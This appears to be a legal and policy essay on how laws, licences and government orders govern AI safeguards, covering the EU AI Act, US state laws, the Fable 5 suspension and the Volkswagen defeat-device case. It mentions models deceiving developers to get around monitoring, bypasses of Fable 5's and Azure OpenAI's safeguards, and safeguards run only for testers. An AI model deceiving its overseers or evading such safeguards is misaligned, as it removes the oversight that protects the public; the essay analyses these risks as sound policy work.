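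A modifier who exceeds the computing threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could consider more than the amount of computing used. But it designed the test to spare most fine-tuners from regulation, and the test measures how much they trained the model, regardless of what the training removed.

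Legal thresholds based on training compute do not cover usage caps. Ansari notes that these thresholds do not account for how people run a finished model. In his example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers once might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts. Raising a cap could therefore make a system more capable without bringing it closer to a legal threshold.

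### Fines and dates

The 2026 Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Commission gives those for models:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
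| Fines on providers of these models | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversight, robustness and modification rules for uses such as hiring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A company that disabled the stop button on a hiring system today would therefore not yet breach Article 14. But a provider of a model with systemic risk must already assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If it removed a classifier it relied on to reduce a systemic risk, it would need another adequate safeguard.

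*Article 99* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of providers' and deployers' duties on high-risk systems. The maximum for providers of general-purpose models is the same. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million. A fine of that size would deter the company in the earlier incentive example, which expected to gain $2 million from removing a safeguard and bear $0.5 million of the harm, even if the chance of detection were only 1 in 400. However, the fine applies only if removing the safeguard breaches a duty.

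EU member states and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). The Omnibus extended the AI Office's supervision to some systems built by the same company as the model inside them. This could help the Office oversee limiters, because a company might move a safeguard between the model and the surrounding software.

### California, New York and Illinois

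California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers, among other things, the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

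These companies can change their frameworks, but the law requires them to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A company could therefore drop a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February, provided it explained why.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because employees may be the only people who know that a limit is no longer in place.

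The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the incentive example, the company would still profit from removing the safeguard even if it were certain to pay that penalty once.

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. As in California, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law also creates an office to oversee them and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

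Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An audit could reveal that a company had stopped using a safeguard it still described in public, which is hard to learn from the company's own reports. Auditors, like embedded evaluators, will need to see more than written policies to detect this.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

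The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that left it would face only criticism and perhaps government pressure. If a company claimed to follow the accord while secretly ignoring it, regulators might be able to use ordinary laws against deceiving customers.

### Usage policies and licences

A provider that runs its own model can enforce its usage policy by suspending an account, ending the contract or suing. Suspension is usually the most effective because it takes effect at once and doesn't require the provider to know who the customer really is.

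A company can sue people whom it cannot stop with a ban. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on its Azure OpenAI service and selling that access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group used, and Microsoft later named four of the defendants. Microsoft relied partly on laws against computer intrusion, which apply whether or not someone has agreed to a contract.

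Usage policies mainly protect the provider from its customers. The provider writes the policy and can usually change it, and a member of the public harmed by a loosened limit generally has no right to enforce the policy. A customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate stronger terms or, like the US defence department, demand that the provider drop its own terms.

Licences for open-weight models can contain similar restrictions. Meta's policy for recent Llama models forbids people from intentionally removing safety measures, which is close to a direct ban on removing a limiter. Meta can terminate the licence of anyone who breaks it, and that person must then stop using the model and delete their copies.

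In practice, Meta has no way to switch off those copies or to check that anyone has deleted them. To enforce its terms, it would first have to find the person who altered the model, who may have published it under a false name from another country. People who downloaded that model from a third party may never have accepted Meta's terms. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights, which could weaken a claim against someone who has no contract with Meta.

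Some licences contain no such restriction. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify the model for almost any purpose. The people most likely to misuse an altered model often lack the assets and reputations that give businesses a reason to follow a licence.

### How the government suspended Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from above the company that ran them:

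| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic withdraws the models within hours |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
| 23 June | A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
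| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models in the United States or abroad. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Checking people at login would not have been enough, because many businesses had built the models into their own tools. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that a foreign employee using such a tool might count as an export too.

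The two sides disagreed about what had prompted the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. A trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

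Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as a narrow technique that essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence and the letter did not explain the concern in detail. In later tests, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The results support Anthropic's view that the bypass added little danger, though Anthropic did the testing itself.

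### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect without the usual public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use export law against the mere use of AI models.

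Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Giving someone a model's weights would probably qualify, but Fable 5's users received only the model's answers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model's technology. Regulators have said that potential access to technology is not itself a release, and they have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. One regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

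The government could argue that access might amount to a gradual release, since competitors can distil a model through its answers. It could also argue, as Rozenshtein suggests, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop a cyberattack tool. Harvard Law Review objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

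The Commerce Department lifted the order a week after Legion Legaltech sued. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, among other conditions. Anthropic also trained the new classifier against the reported technique. It promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

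### For and against a government off-switch

The best reason to give a government this power is that it does not share the company's commercial reasons for keeping a model available. It can also act quickly: the Fable 5 order took effect within hours. If officials had been right about the danger, waiting for a court or a new law could have given attackers weeks to act. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe deployments, and its chief executive had called for one days before the letter arrived.

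Arguments against the power mostly concern how a government might use it. The letter came without warning and set no published standard that other developers could follow. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Even if the order was justified, these facts made it look like a punishment. Anthropic argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow bypass would stop new releases across the industry.

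The order also seriously harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Businesses lost a tool they had built into their products, and defenders lost a model they could use to find flaws. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem. The government also could not have ordered Moonshot to withdraw Kimi.

The order came with no published rule for when to apply it, and it could be lifted only by negotiation. A law could supply both a rule and a procedure for lifting such orders. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure, and Anthropic has asked for a transparent process based on technical facts. Anthropic has also proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily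 others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Developers should not be the only ones to set these scores, because the scores would determine whether a company can keep its product on the market.

A fair procedure might still need to let the government suspend a model in an emergency. The suspension could expire after a few days, like an emergency override inside a company, unless an independent body or a court renewed it. The government would then have to produce evidence early, and the company could not keep a dangerous model running during a long dispute.

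### Volkswagen and the ban on defeat devices

The US Clean Air Act contains the kind of rule that the AI Act lacks. It forbids manufacturers to sell or install parts that defeat a vehicle's emission controls. Regulators define a defeat device as a feature that makes the controls less effective in normal driving, with narrow exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. A manufacturer breaks the rule by fitting the device, even if nobody can show that it harmed a particular person.

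From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an official test from signals such as steering, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, which improved the car's performance and reduced wear on its parts.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the permitted amount. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it.

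Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software. California's regulators tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. The company admitted using the defeat device in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the device.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay US authorities $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of the roughly 590,000 affected cars in the country. A separate settlement of up to $14.7 billion paid for buying back or repairing cars and for environmental programmes. US courts sent two employees to prison.

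Similar rules for AI would have to allow for limits that change often, sometimes for good reasons. Car regulators had a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides and a standard test, while AI companies have no agreed standard for how many dangerous requests a classifier may miss. But a law could forbid companies from secretly weakening a declared safeguard, or from running it only for testers, without forbidding every change. It could, for example, allow a company to retrain an overcautious classifier if it did so publicly.

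California's law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published frameworks. If a company's framework promised to run a classifier for all users, but the company ran it only for users it recognised as evaluators, its claim to be following the framework would be false. A company could avoid this by promising less in its framework, because the law leaves most of the choice of safeguards to the developer.
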